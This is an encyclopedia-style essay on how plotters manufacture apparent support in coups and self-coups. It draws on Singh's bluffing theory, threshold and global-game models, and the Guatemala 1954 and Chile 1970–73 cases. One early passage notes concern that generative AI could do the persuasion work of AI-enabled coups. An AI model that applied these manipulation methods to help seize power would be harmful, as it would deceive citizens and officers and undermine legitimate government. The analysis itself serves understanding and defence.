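# Manufactured Consent in Illegitimate Seizures of Power

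## What manufactured consent means and why a seizure of power needs support

Manufactured consent is real or apparent public support that someone produces by deliberately manipulating information, usually while hiding the manipulation. A seizure of power is the use of unlawful means to take or extend control of a state, whether by soldiers, officials or an elected leader. Seizures of power often involve manufactured consent. Officers who overthrow a president tend to go on television within hours and say that the nation needed them to act, and presidents who shut down a parliament tend to say that enemies of the people had captured it. They want legitimacy, which is the belief among those who must obey that a ruler has the right to rule.

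The methods are fairly stable. Plotters discredit the outgoing government or the election that produced it, let wavering officers think the rest of the army has already joined the coup, fill a square with supporters, take control of the broadcasters, pay for praise, and hold a vote afterwards. Most of this used to need many willing people. Generative AI can now do part of it, which is one reason some researchers worry about AI-enabled coups, seizures of power in which AI systems do the work of many human supporters.

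### Where the phrase comes from

The American journalist Walter Lippmann wrote about "the manufacture of consent" in *Public Opinion* (1922). He argued that citizens of a large country cannot see for themselves most of what they vote on. They act on pictures in their heads, and whoever supplies those pictures has considerable control over what they agree to. Lippmann, who had written propaganda leaflets in the First World War, found this troubling. He proposed that independent bodies of experts supply governments with reliable facts.

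Chomsky (1991), in *Deterring Democracy*, quotes Lippmann as saying that "the manufacture of consent" had become "a self-conscious art and a regular organ of popular government". Lippmann made the milder claim that persuasion had become a self-conscious art, though the two phrases appear close together in his book.

Edward Bernays, one of the founders of public relations, called engineering consent "the very essence of the democratic process" in *The Engineering of Consent* (1947), because it rests on the freedom to persuade. Most of the essay is practical advice on studying the public, choosing themes that appeal to its motives, working through the leaders of existing groups, and creating events that count as news. Bernays justified the practice partly by claiming that the average American adult had six years of schooling and that leaders often could not wait for everyone to understand.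 But he also conceded that demagogues can use the same techniques just as successfully, and that people who do not deserve good will can keep it "long enough to do a lot of damage", which in a coup may be only a few days.

Herman and Chomsky, in *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), turned the phrase into an accusation against the American press. Their "propaganda model" consists of five filters through which money and power shape the news: concentrated ownership, dependence on advertising, reliance on official sources, organised complaints against unwelcome coverage, and anticommunism. The filters can work without anyone planning them. According to Monthly Review's *The Propaganda Model Revisited*, editors and journalists were largely unaware of the compromises they made, which seemed natural to them.

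In a seizure of power, "manufactured consent" has a narrower sense, in which a plotter with an unlawful aim typically hides who is speaking or knows the message is false. Herman and Chomsky, by contrast, describe a system that produces agreement without a plotter, and Bernays mostly describes legal persuasion in a country with a free press. The word "consent" is broader here than in their work, because it has to include hired crowds who take part only for the money. The line between manufactured consent and ordinary campaign spin remains blurry.

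### Coups, self-coups and slower routes

Political scientists long disagreed about what to count as a coup. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compared fourteen earlier studies and settled on an attempt, both illegal and overt, by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting chief executive. Each part of that does some work:

- The target has to be the chief executive. When Nepalese police revolted against their officers over bad rations, that was a mutiny.
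- The perpetrators have to come from inside the state, though they need not be soldiers. Foreigners may help, as the CIA did in Iran in 1953. Tanzania's army driving out Idi Amin in 1979 does not count.
- The act has to be illegal. A Thai general who bluntly advised the prime minister to step down in 2008, during mass protests, had broken no law.
- There has to be a visible move to take power. Powell and Thyne drop plots and rumours, partly because governments have reason to invent them as an excuse for repression.

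Powell and Thyne count coup attempts even if nobody dies. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary. The Soviet plotters of 1991 kept Mikhail Gorbachev out of office for only three days, so their coup counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne considered defining success by whether the plotters got the government they wanted, but decided against it because coup leaders almost always talk about democracy and freedom, so nobody can reliably establish what they want. Their dataset has 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. They still apply the seven-day rule when they update it. When a coup attempt took place in Niger on 29 August 2026, Powell entered it the same day and left the outcome open for up to a week. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, uses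 a broader definition that includes conspiracies, and lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026, 472 of them completed coups.

Powell and Thyne also excluded 52 self-coups, or *autogolpes*, in which a leader already in office unlawfully takes extra power. A recent example is from South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and troops tried to enter the opposition-controlled National Assembly. The decree lasted a few hours. The political scientists John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright classed it as a self-coup in Asia Times. Yoon defended it as a lawful use of presidential power, but the Constitutional Court disagreed and unanimously upheld his impeachment on 4 April 2025, according to the German research institute GIGA.

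Counts of self-coups vary a lot with the definition. Chin and Wright count 46 by democratically elected leaders since 1945. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, counts 147 worldwide between 1950 and 2022, plus 90 that did not quite qualify, and notes that scholars do not even agree on where and when self-coups have happened. Chin and Wright's count includes Donald Trump's pressure on local officials and Vice President Mike Pence to overturn the 2020 US election result, though Trump's defenders reject the self-coup label. Chin and Wright also find that more than four in five self-coup attempts by elected leaders succeed, compared with about half of ordinary coup attempts, presumably because a sitting leader already holds the offices that other plotters must capture.

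*On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) describes the promissory coup, in which plotters present the removal of an elected government as a defence of democracy and promise elections soon. Such coups made up 35 percent of successful coups before 1990 and 85 percent afterwards. The general who led Haiti's coup in 1991 called it "a correction of the democratic process". The promise is a bid for consent, but it does not reliably predict what follows. Bermeo followed twelve promissory coups in democracies between 1990 and 2012 and found that political and civil rights later improved substantially in only one country, Lesotho, though Fiji's coup was too recent to judge.

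Executive aggrandizement, Bermeo's other term, is slower. An elected leader weakens the checks on executive power one at a time, through votes, referendums and decrees. In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won a 2010 referendum on a package that let the president name fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges. Within six months of a 2014 law, more than three thousand judges had lost their posts. As long as each step is lawful, this is not a seizure of power in the strict sense. Chin and Wright likewise do not count Evo Morales's escape from term limits in Bolivia in 2017 as a seizure of power, because the courts approved it. In such cases the leader can point to a real vote, and the dispute is over how voters came to cast it.

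Bermeo thought self-coups were dying out, having found only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. Chin and Wright now find that a third of all self-coup attempts by elected leaders since 1946 happened in the most recent decade. Different definitions explain some of the gap, but most of the rise seems to have happened after the period Bermeo studied.

### Why guns are not enough

David Hume pointed out in 1741 that the governed always have force on their side because there are so many of them, and that "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion". This is true even of a dictator with tanks. A few hundred soldiers can take a presidential palace overnight, but they cannot also collect the taxes, run the ports and pay the teachers. Each soldier also has to decide whether to follow an order, partly by guessing what the others will do. This makes a coup a coordination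 problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect others to do.

Four audiences matter most: soldiers, officials and political elites, the public, and foreign governments.

A seizure of power usually fails without support from soldiers. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried to take power in 1962 and failed because support did not spread through the army. GIGA summarizes the scholarship as showing that a self-coup succeeds only with at least tacit support from the security forces. During South Korea's martial law crisis, troops arrived in Seoul but were reluctant to use force. In OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025), the political scientist Kang Won-taek traces part of that reluctance to the memory of May 1980, when the military then in power killed civilians in Gwangju.

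The support of officials and party elites also matters. Yoon had apparently not secured the backing of even the governing party's leaders, which Chin and Wright call very unusual. All 190 legislators present voted to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's own party. In Chin and Wright's data, most failed self-coups fail because military and party elites defect.

The public's influence is mostly indirect. Large crowds make soldiers nervous, and some soldiers then change sides, though this effect is easy to overrate. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) cites a study of 46 cases between 1989 and 2011 in which a government's violent response to unarmed protest killed more than 25 people. The killing set off wider mobilisation in 30 percent of the cases and defections from the security forces in only 17 percent. A new ruler with weak control of the army would still want to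 avoid that risk.

Foreign governments control recognition, aid and trade, and they occasionally intervene directly, as in 1994, when they returned Haiti's elected president to office. Chin and Wright suspect that self-coups have become more common partly because democracies are less willing to punish coups, but they say the question needs more research. Goldsmith's initial statistical analysis suggests that economic aid given after a self-coup tends to lower the chance of competitive elections.

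Not all of these audiences need to be enthusiastic. Most of the public only needs to stay at home. A foreign ministry may settle for an election date, and an officer may only need to believe that they would be resisting alone.

### Real, deceived and faked support

Suppose ten thousand people gather in a capital city to cheer a new junta, a government of officers who took power by force. They look the same on television, but they came for different reasons. Some had good reasons to hate the old government and are glad it is gone. Others came because the radio told them, falsely, that the president had sold the country's gold mines. Others were brought by bus and paid a day's wage.

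The people in the first group are giving real support, and calling it manufactured would be both wrong and insulting. Support won by deception is also sincere, but it depends on a false belief and may not outlast it. The people from the bus are faking support. Passing off a paid or scripted campaign as spontaneous is usually called astroturfing, and online the supposed supporters may not exist. One rough test is to ask what would happen if everyone learned the facts. Those with real grievances would stay, many of the deceived would leave, and the hired would go when the money stopped. Real crowds are a mixture of these groups, and outsiders who need to call a coup "popular" or "staged" often misjudge them in both directions.

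Manipulation can change what people believe about the world, for example that the last election was stolen, or what they believe about each other, for example that everyone else supports the army. The second kind can work even on someone who has not been fooled about the facts.

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when social or political pressure leads people to state views they do not hold. In his account, people weigh what they want, what they risk by showing it, and the discomfort of lying. Speaking out becomes less risky as more people do it, so each person has a threshold, the share of others who must already be openly opposed before they will join.

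In an example of the kind Kuran uses, ten people differ in how many others must openly oppose the ruler before they will join. One will oppose the ruler even alone. Two need two others, and the rest need three, four, five, six, seven, eight and ten. The first person speaks up and nobody follows, because nobody is willing to be second. But if one of the two people who need two others needed only one, that person would join, then the other would, then the person who needs three, and so on until nine of the ten were in open opposition, though hardly anyone's private opinion had changed.

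By faking applause and hiding dissent, a ruler can keep visible opposition below the level at which the next person would speak out. This can work without changing anyone's mind. A quiet capital after a coup is therefore weak evidence of approval, and so is a favorable poll, since respondents may also misstate their views.

### Rulers who depend on managed information

Guriev and Treisman argue that this kind of management has become the main method of many modern autocrats. Stalin and Mao terrorised people openly, whereas "informational autocrats" lead citizens to believe, reasonably but wrongly, that the ruler is competent and public-spirited. In their model, a ruler is either competent or not, and only a small informed elite can observe which. The public revolts if it concludes that the ruler is incompetent. An incompetent ruler therefore spends money that could have raised living standards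 on buying the elite's silence, censoring it and broadcasting propaganda.

Their evidence comes from leaders of non-democracies who first took power after 1945 and lasted at least five years. Of those who took power in the 1980s, 62 percent had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28 percent of those who took power in the 2000s. The share that held more than a thousand political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59 percent of those who took power in the 1970s to 16 percent of those who did so in the 2000s. Better reporting should have pushed the later figures up, so the real fall may be larger. In speeches, words related to violence made up 1.41 percent of the vocabulary of overt dictators and 0.51 percent of that of informational autocrats, close to the 0.65 percent for democratic leaders. The speech evidence is weaker, since it covers only five informational autocrats,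 chosen partly because enough of their speeches were available. In Gallup polling, highly educated people are more critical of their government than others in authoritarian states but more approving in democracies, which is roughly what we would expect if informed people were harder to fool.

In an interview with Laczó (2022), *Democracy Depends on Those Who Are Harder to Fool*, Treisman estimated that in 2015 more than 40 percent of leaders in non-democracies were "spin dictators" of this sort and fewer than 20 percent ruled purely by fear. Treisman accepts that polls under such regimes are hard to read, but thinks that Vladimir Putin and Viktor Orbán were genuinely popular in their early years. Some of that popularity would count as real support and some as support won by deception, but it is difficult to say how much of each.

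The five-year rule limits how well the theory applies to coups. Failed plotters and short-lived juntas are missing from the data, and the share of these dictators who first came to office by election rose from 14 percent in the 1970s group to 56 percent in the 2000s group. The theory therefore fits an elected leader who extends a term better than it fits an officer in the first week after a coup. Leaders who fit the theory do not always keep relying on spin. Treisman says that Putin moved from spin to fear between 2018 and 2022, Venezuela in the transition from Hugo Chávez to Nicolás Maduro, and Erdoğan after the failed coup of 2016. Treisman regards this as a desperate measure that leaders take when spin no longer works well enough.

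## How a false impression of support can decide a coup

Officers who launch a coup have only a few hours to shape opinion, whereas spin dictators have years. The opinion that matters most is that of other officers, most of whom had no part in the plot and now have to pick a side. Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to make their victory look certain, and if enough officers believe them, the coup succeeds.

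Singh, a political scientist, spent 300 hours talking with participants in ten Ghanaian coup attempts and analysed every known attempt worldwide from 1950 to 2000, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016). He rejects older accounts that treated a coup as a battle, won by the stronger or more skilful side, or as a kind of election, won by the side with more support. Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017) reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed said their own politics had little to do with which side they chose. They wanted to be on the winning side, partly for the sake of their soldiers, and many also feared a civil war. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh describes officers who preferred one side but backed the other because it seemed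 to be winning and they thought a long fight would be worse for the country.

### The game officers play

Singh models the choice as a game called the battle of the sexes, in which a couple want different evenings out but would both rather go together than alone. The numbers below, invented to show the logic, are the payoffs to a commander who prefers the government but most wants to avoid a divided army.

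| | The rest of the army backs the coup | The rest of the army backs the government |
|---|---|---|
| Commander backs the coup | 1 | 0 |
| Commander backs the government | 0 | 2 |

Suppose a commander values backing a successful coup at 1, backing a government that survives at 2, and backing the losing side at 0. If p is the commander's estimate of the probability that the rest of the army will back the coup, then joining the coup is worth p on average and backing the government is worth 2(1 − p), so the coup is the better choice once p is above two-thirds. A commander who dislikes the coup will therefore join it anyway if someone can raise their estimate past that point. A more loyal commander, who values backing a surviving government at 5 instead of 2, joins only if p is above five-sixths.

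Sutton (2016), in a review of *Seizing Power*, points out that the theory assumes both factions care more about avoiding bloodshed within the army than about their own interests and beliefs. The zero in the bottom-left cell of the table reflects this assumption. If the commander would rather fight than serve the coup's leaders, that cell is worth more than 1, and the commander will not join the coup whatever their estimate of p.

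Singh calls pushing up everyone's estimate "making a fact". Plotters bluff senior officers into thinking that most of the army has already defected, and the officers then defect to avoid being left behind. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*, Singh says that plotters' claims to be in control are usually premature. Reporters who announce that "the military" has taken over may be helping one faction of the army against another.

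Plotters have every reason to lie, so officers should discount what they hear, but some claims are harder to fake than others. When generals appear on television under their own names, they are risking their lives, so viewers can reasonably infer that they expect to win. An anonymous statement read by a newscaster is much less convincing. An officer who hears a national broadcast also learns something he wouldn't learn from a private message, which is that every other officer has heard the plotters claim to be winning and is now thinking about how to respond. Game theorists call this common knowledge. Singh thought in 2016 that Twitter was poor at producing it, because it spread information widely but privately.

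### Ten garrisons and one lie

The thresholds in Kuran's account of dissent also apply to garrisons. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had earlier modeled such thresholds in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using a crowd of a hundred potential rioters. If their thresholds run from 0 to 99, all hundred riot, but if the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only one does. Someone who saw only the results would probably think that one crowd was furious and the other calm.

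Suppose a country has ten garrisons, which will join a coup once 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 others have joined, respectively. The garrison with a threshold of 0 rises on its own. Every other garrison is waiting for at least two to join, so the coup stalls there.

Then the plotters falsely broadcast that three garrisons have joined. Both garrisons with a threshold of 2 join, and so does the one with a threshold of 3. Four garrisons have now risen, which is more than the plotters claimed. The garrison waiting for four joins next, then the one waiting for five, and so on until all ten have joined.

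No garrison changed its threshold. The plotters only changed how much support three of the ten garrisons thought the coup had. In the earlier example of ten dissidents, by contrast, somebody had to become a little braver before the others would follow.

The lie also only has to last until those three garrisons move. If a journalist exposes it before then, only one garrison will have joined the coup. Exposing it an hour after they move gives nobody a reason to go home, because each of the four garrisons already has as many others with it as it wanted. Early corrections are therefore much more useful than accurate ones that arrive the next day.

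But a false broadcast can't save every coup. If the thresholds were 0, 2, 2, 3, 6, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 9, as they might be in an army more loyal to its president, the same broadcast would bring in three more garrisons, making four. The coup would then stop, because the next three are waiting for six. The plotters would need to claim six, which is harder to believe when only one garrison has visibly risen. If six of the garrisons would never join, no broadcast could get the coup past four.

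Governments can also use this effect. Orbach notes that in 1991 Boris Yeltsin's side spread word that soldiers were deserting the Soviet coup plotters.

### Rank, and the evidence from Ghana

Singh sorted coup attempts by the rank of their leaders: generals at the top, majors to colonels in the middle, and captains, sergeants and ordinary soldiers at the bottom. He found that the higher the rank, the more likely the coup was to succeed. If coups were battles, we would instead expect leaders with direct command of troops to do well. Singh thinks generals succeed more often because they can most easily shape what the rest of the army believes. They can call meetings and speak through the normal chain of command, and other officers assume that a general knows what the army will do. Plotters at the bottom have none of these advantages, and their coups are more likely to turn violent. Coups are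 also more likely to succeed where earlier ones have, which fits the theory because officers who have seen one coup work will expect others to back the next one.

Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, give Singh's totals as 471 attempts and 238 successes. Their own data, covering 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017, also show that coups from the top succeed much more often. But they define the top by membership of the ruling elite, such as being defence minister or sitting in a junta. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel both when he led Egypt's 1952 coup and when he pushed out General Naguib in 1954, but they class the first as a coup from below and the second as one from above, because by then he sat in the junta. The pattern therefore holds under a different definition, though it isn't clear that information explains it. Sutton objects that senior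 officers may simply control more force, and that two correlates, rank and past outcomes, are a weak basis for a theory.

The case for the theory therefore relies heavily on Ghana, where Singh reconstructed seven events between 1967 and 1981. In 1978, members of the ruling military council forced the head of state, General Acheampong, to resign without a fight. In June 1979, junior soldiers freed Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings, who was on trial for a failed mutiny the month before, and overthrew the same council. Unlike the 1978 coup, this one was bloody, as Singh would predict, and the army commander died resisting it.

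The April 1967 attempt is the most useful for judging the bluff itself. Lieutenant S. B. Arthur, of a reconnaissance regiment based at Ho, announced on Radio Ghana that he had taken over the country, according to EAUMF's *NLC member Lt. Gen. Emmanuel Kotoka killed in coup attempt*. His men killed General Kotoka, a member of the ruling council, after heavy fighting. Singh argues that the attempt nearly succeeded because the broadcast created a "fog of coup", in which senior officers could not tell who was in charge and hesitated to resist. Firepower does seem a poor explanation for how a lieutenant from a provincial regiment could leave control of the capital in doubt. But the coup collapsed the same day, and a military tribunal had Arthur executed.

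Beth Rabinowitz, a political scientist who reviewed the book in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, reads the same events differently. The coup collapsed when loyal mid-level officers confronted the plotters and arrested them. In her view, this shows that loyalty mattered more than messaging, which makes 1967 an odd example to choose. Both readings seem partly right, because the broadcast gave the plotters some time before loyal officers ended the coup. Rabinowitz also objects to Singh's use of 1975, when Acheampong purged mid-level officers and centralised power in his own hands. Scholars don't usually count that as a coup.

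Orbach criticizes Singh's sample. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from one country, and the statistics start in 1950, which leaves out the coups of interwar Europe and Japan. Armies with stronger ideologies may behave differently from the officers in Accra in the 1970s.

Singh concludes from the theory that popular opinion hardly matters to whether a coup succeeds, and says there is no evidence for the common belief that it matters. A reviewer for Good Authority, a political science site, once argued that another coup in Lesotho was unlikely because most people there rejected military rule in surveys, but conceded the point after an exchange with Singh. If Singh is right, the crowds that juntas show on television matter mainly because of what soldiers infer from them.

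### Why officers who expect lies still act on them

Bluffing works even on officers who know that plotters bluff. Economists have studied this with "global games", models of coordination in which each person has a slightly different and slightly wrong estimate of the government's strength.

In *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) build a model of this kind for coups that they can fit to real data. A coup succeeds if the share of potential participants who join is at least θ, the strength of the regime. Someone who joins gains b if the coup succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. When everyone's information is almost exact, the coup succeeds if and only if θ is at most b/(1 + b). Roughly, this is because an undecided officer has no idea how many others will join, so every share from nobody to everybody seems equally likely. The chance that the share reaches θ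 is then 1 − θ, and joining is worthwhile if (1 − θ)b is greater than θ, which rearranges to θ < b/(1 + b).

If participants stand to lose as much from failure as they would gain from success, the coup can topple any regime that half of them could bring down. If they stand to lose three times as much as they would gain, it can topple only regimes that a quarter of them could bring down. So a coup can fail even when everyone would gain from its success and together they could easily win. Baker and colleagues note that laboratory experiments have given only limited support to global games' predictions about how people coordinate, and that models of people who reason only a few steps ahead often do better. Frightened officers probably don't make such calculations either, but they can be drawn towards the side they expect to win without doing so.

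Nobody lies in that model. Edmond (2013), in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, adds a regime that can pay to make itself look stronger than it is. Citizens know that the regime has a motive to do this and adjust for it, but they can't adjust perfectly, because a strong regime and a weaker regime that exaggerates can look the same. The game has a single equilibrium, and Edmond's main result concerns what happens when information improves:

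- If the number of sources stays the same but each one becomes precise enough, the regime becomes harder to overthrow. This is the surprising part. People lean more on sources that they think are accurate, so a regime that manages to distort those sources moves more people at once.
- If the number of sources grows, so that people know more in total and the regime has more to manipulate, the regime becomes easier to overthrow. The exception is when there are strong economies of scale in controlling information, meaning that distorting a hundred outlets costs little more than distorting ten.

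Edmond describes a government trying to prevent an uprising, which is a junta's position from its first day. Plotters bluff in the opposite direction, by exaggerating the strength of the attack. The exception about economies of scale matters a good deal if one person can easily make it look as if many independent people are speaking.

In *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup*, Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin model a coup in which an officer knows whether the ruler is good or bad, but citizens don't. Officers have more to gain from removing a bad ruler, so citizens reasonably treat a coup as evidence that the ruler is bad and become less willing to protest against it. The officer always moves against a bad ruler, and can sometimes bluff by deposing a good one, because citizens can't tell the difference. If half of all rulers are bad, and officers depose every bad ruler and a quarter of the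 good ones, citizens who hear of a coup should think it 80 percent likely that the ruler was bad, even though they know that some officers are bluffing. Boleslavsky and colleagues conclude that a dictator who fears a palace coup may do better with a somewhat free press, because citizens who have independent evidence that the ruler is good are more likely to protest and reverse the coup.

### Guatemala, 1954

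The best-documented attempt to win a coup by creating a false impression of support was the CIA's operation against Jacobo Árbenz, Guatemala's elected president. Árbenz had redistributed land belonging to the United Fruit Company and had Communists among his advisers, and in 1953 the Eisenhower administration authorised the CIA to remove him. Nick Cullather's *Operation PBSUCCESS*, an internal CIA history that the agency declassified in 1997, describes the operation.

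The exiled colonel Carlos Castillo Armas led about 480 rebels, who had no prospect of beating Guatemala's army of several thousand. The CIA therefore set out to make his force seem much larger. From 1 May 1954 a station called the Voice of Liberation urged Guatemalans to revolt. It claimed to broadcast from the Guatemalan jungle, but exiles recorded the programmes in Miami and the transmitter was outside the country. The CIA was also lucky that the government's own station was off the air for about three weeks while engineers replaced its antenna. After Castillo Armas crossed the border in mid-June, the Voice of Liberation reported large rebel columns closing in on the capital, and CIA pilots flew raids that made the reports more believable.

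The invasion went badly on the ground. At Gualán, about thirty soldiers held off a rebel column of more than a hundred. At Puerto Barrios, police and armed dockworkers drove the attackers away. But the officers whom Árbenz had sent to the main front at Zacapa refused to fight. The high command then turned against him, and he resigned on 27 June. Castillo Armas was president within weeks. CIA officers told Eisenhower in a briefing on their victory that the rebels had lost one man, although the agency's own records showed dozens of dead.

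Historians disagree about how much the radio contributed to Árbenz's fall. David Atlee Phillips, who ran the station for the CIA, gave it a large share of the credit in his memoir, *The Night Watch* (1977). He described getting a defecting air force pilot drunk, secretly recording him urging his comrades to follow, and broadcasting the tape, after which Árbenz grounded his planes. *Bitter Fruit* (1982), by the journalists Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer, also gives the deception a major role.

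Piero Gleijeses, who interviewed many of the Guatemalans involved for *Shattered Hope* (1991), gives more weight to the officers' fear of the United States. They thought that if they crushed Castillo Armas, American troops might invade. Washington had given them reason to think so by sending arms to Honduras and Nicaragua and having its navy stop ships bound for Guatemala. When the rebels lost aircraft, Eisenhower approved replacements.

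Gleijeses's account seems more convincing about the army. Officers at the front could best see how few rebels there were, so reports of rebel columns that did not exist should have fooled them least. The broadcasts probably did more to unsettle Árbenz and people in the capital. On this reading Guatemala still fits Singh's theory, since officers deserted Árbenz, whom many had served willingly, because they expected him to lose. But they expected this because of what they believed about American power, and most of that was true. If the bluff about the rebels worked, it was because the American power behind them was real.

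### Loyalty and weapons

Rabinowitz's broader objection is that the success of plotters' messaging may partly reflect existing opinion of the government. Plotters may be able to broadcast their message and convince officers only because the army already thinks the government has lost its right to rule. Plotters may also fail to put together a convincing message because the government is popular, which Rabinowitz suspects explains several failed coups against Rawlings in the early 1980s. In Turkey in 2016, plotters took control of the state broadcaster, but their coup still failed.

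Singh replies that the content of the message matters as well as control of broadcasting. He argues that Hugo Chávez's 1992 coup attempt in Venezuela had wide support but failed because the plotters' message was garbled. The problem with this defence is that it can explain almost any result afterwards, since whenever a coup fails despite a broadcast, the failure can be blamed on the quality of the broadcast.

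Orbach's two cases show how loyalty limits what officers will believe. On 20 July 1944, German officers trying to overthrow Hitler assured others that the whole army was with them, and this influenced many for some hours, while nobody knew whether Hitler was alive. Once Joseph Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler had survived, even supporters of the coup began to desert. The plotters kept repeating their claim, but officers who knew how devoted the soldiers were to Hitler no longer found it credible. In Tokyo in February 1936, wavering generals had started to think that a revolt by junior officers might win. Then the emperor ordered them to suppress it, and since officers regarded him as divine, who else had joined no longer mattered much. In terms of the ten garrisons, loyalty to Hitler or to the emperor raised most of the thresholds above any level of support that the plotters could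 plausibly claim.

The garrison calculation also gives every garrison equal weight. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) drops that assumption. It still models a coup as a coordination problem, but only within the elite, and a participant's weight depends on their arms, command and closeness to the centre of power. People with none of these add nothing, so a street mob does not count as a small coup. A tank battalion next to the palace could outweigh the other nine garrisons put together, and a broadcast that nine distant garrisons had joined would then be useless even if it were true.

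Capozza also questions what success rates show, because plotters choose when to move and do so as soon as the odds justify the risk of hanging. The success rate therefore reflects how much risk plotters will accept, which would explain why it has stayed near one-half while coups have become much rarer. If this is right, any difference between the success rates of generals and sergeants partly reflects how long each group waited for a good moment. Capozza adds that the success rate is highest for the actors with the least firepower, which is hard to reconcile with Sutton's suggestion that generals win because they have more of it.

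Fear plays a role in Capozza's model but not in Granovetter's. Because winners purge losers, undecided people hurry to join instead of waiting to see what happens, and a reputation for savagery helps plotters up to a point. Beyond that point, the junta is so frightening that nobody wants to share power with it.

Singh and Capozza agree that officers act on what they expect other powerful people to do, but they differ on whose choices count. On Singh's account, a junta's long list of supporting units is dangerous even if it is false, while on Capozza's the length is unimportant and it is better to find out whether the presidential guard is on the list.

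## Discrediting the government or the election beforehand

Rabinowitz suspected that a coup broadcast works only on officers who have already turned against the government. Plotters and their allies often spend months or years trying to turn officers against it and to make a coup at least tolerable to everyone else.

The commander in the earlier payoff table, who preferred the government, would join a coup only if it seemed at least two-thirds likely to win over the army. That threshold falls to one-half if a year of scandal leaves the commander indifferent between the two sides, and to one-third if the commander comes to value a successful coup twice as highly as a surviving government. The plotters then need a much smaller bluff on the night of the coup.

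A campaign to discredit a government or an election needs money, outlets and a grievance, preferably one with some truth in it. Plotters without a newspaper can use rumour, and rumours circulated before Niger's coup in 2023. The campaign can target the government's record or the vote that put it in office. Attacking the vote does more damage, because people who think a government is incompetent can wait for the next election, but people who think the count is rigged have no reason to wait. In Chile the government's opponents mostly attacked its record, while in Myanmar and Brazil they attacked the vote.

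### Chile, 1970–73

Salvador Allende, a Marxist, came first in Chile's presidential election of September 1970 with 36.3 percent of the vote. Since nobody had a majority, Congress had to choose, and on 24 October it chose Allende by 153 votes to 35. Between the two votes, President Nixon ordered the CIA to stop him, by a military coup if necessary. The Chilean plotters all thought they first had to kidnap General René Schneider, the army commander, who insisted that the army respect the constitution. On 22 October one group tried to kidnap him and fatally wounded him. The CIA had encouraged this group but withdrew its support a few days before the attempt. The killing shocked the armed forces, and the other plotters shelved their plans. Analysts had warned that the army was too committed to the constitution to act, according to a CIA report to Congress (2000).

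The main source on what the United States did next is the Church Committee's *Covert Action in Chile 1963-1973* (1975), a US Senate staff study that drew on secret CIA files. It gives several totals for covert spending:

- $8 million between the 1970 election and the coup of September 1973, in the study's overview.
- About $7 million for 1970–73 in the detailed account, which includes projects that the CIA could approve by itself.
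- $6.5 million spent, out of $8.8 million authorised, if we count only what the 40 Committee approved between March 1970 and October 1973. This was the group of senior officials who reviewed major covert operations.

Seven million dollars is about two dollars for each of the 3.6 million votes Chileans cast in March 1973. It bought more in Chile than the official exchange rate implies, because the CIA could change dollars on the black market, often at up to five times that rate.

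More than half of the money that the 40 Committee approved went to opposition parties. The largest sum for a single outlet went to El Mercurio, the main Santiago daily. The committee authorised $700,000 for the paper on 9 September 1971 and $965,000 on 11 April 1972, and the CIA spent $1.5 million on it. The argument for paying was that Allende was trying to close the paper. His government did withdraw its advertising and interfere with the paper's newsprint supply. But a month before the first payment, US intelligence agencies had jointly judged that El Mercurio was managing to stay independent, and the Church Committee found that the press stayed free throughout Allende's presidency. Even so, the threat to press freedom became the main theme of the international propaganda against him.

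The CIA also produced material for party newspapers, opposition radio stations and several television programmes. It paid over three-quarters of the budget of a research organisation whose staff drafted many of the opposition's bills. A Chilean who heard the same complaint from a newspaper, a radio host and a senator could reasonably have thought they were independent of one another.

A CIA project renewal memorandum concluded that El Mercurio and the other outlets the agency supported had "played an important role in setting the stage" for the coup. But people who want to continue a project have a reason to claim results. The committee does not estimate how much El Mercurio changed its readers' opinions compared with those of people who did not read it.

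The best test at the time was the congressional election of March 1973. The CIA hoped that the opposition would win the two-thirds majority it needed to impeach Allende. The opposition won 54.7 percent of the vote, while Allende's coalition won 43.4 percent and gained seats. The coalition's share was higher than Allende's 36.3 percent in 1970 but lower than its 49.7 percent in the 1971 local elections. The National Security Archive's *Chile's Coup at 50* (2023), which draws on declassified cables, shows that many CIA officials took the result as proof that propaganda had failed and that only the army could remove Allende. In April a group of them complained in a memorandum that American support had "lulled" the main opposition parties into thinking they could survive until the 1976 election. They wanted economic chaos and tension that would make people "come to desire military intervention".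 The State Department and some senior CIA officials opposed this, and the 40 Committee's last grant, $1 million in August 1973, was still unspent when the coup came.

Chileans could see that the economy was collapsing without reading about it in a newspaper. Edwards (2024), in *Inflation and the Corruption of Currency in Latin America*, calculates that prices in the six months to August 1973 were rising at an annual rate of more than 1,500 percent. He blames the government for printing money to cover its deficit and the losses of nationalised firms. The money supply grew by 136 percent in 1971, against a planned 47 percent. He also blames the government for holding down the prices of over three thousand goods, which emptied the shops. In his view, the inflation turned the middle class against Allende and explains much of its early support for the coup.

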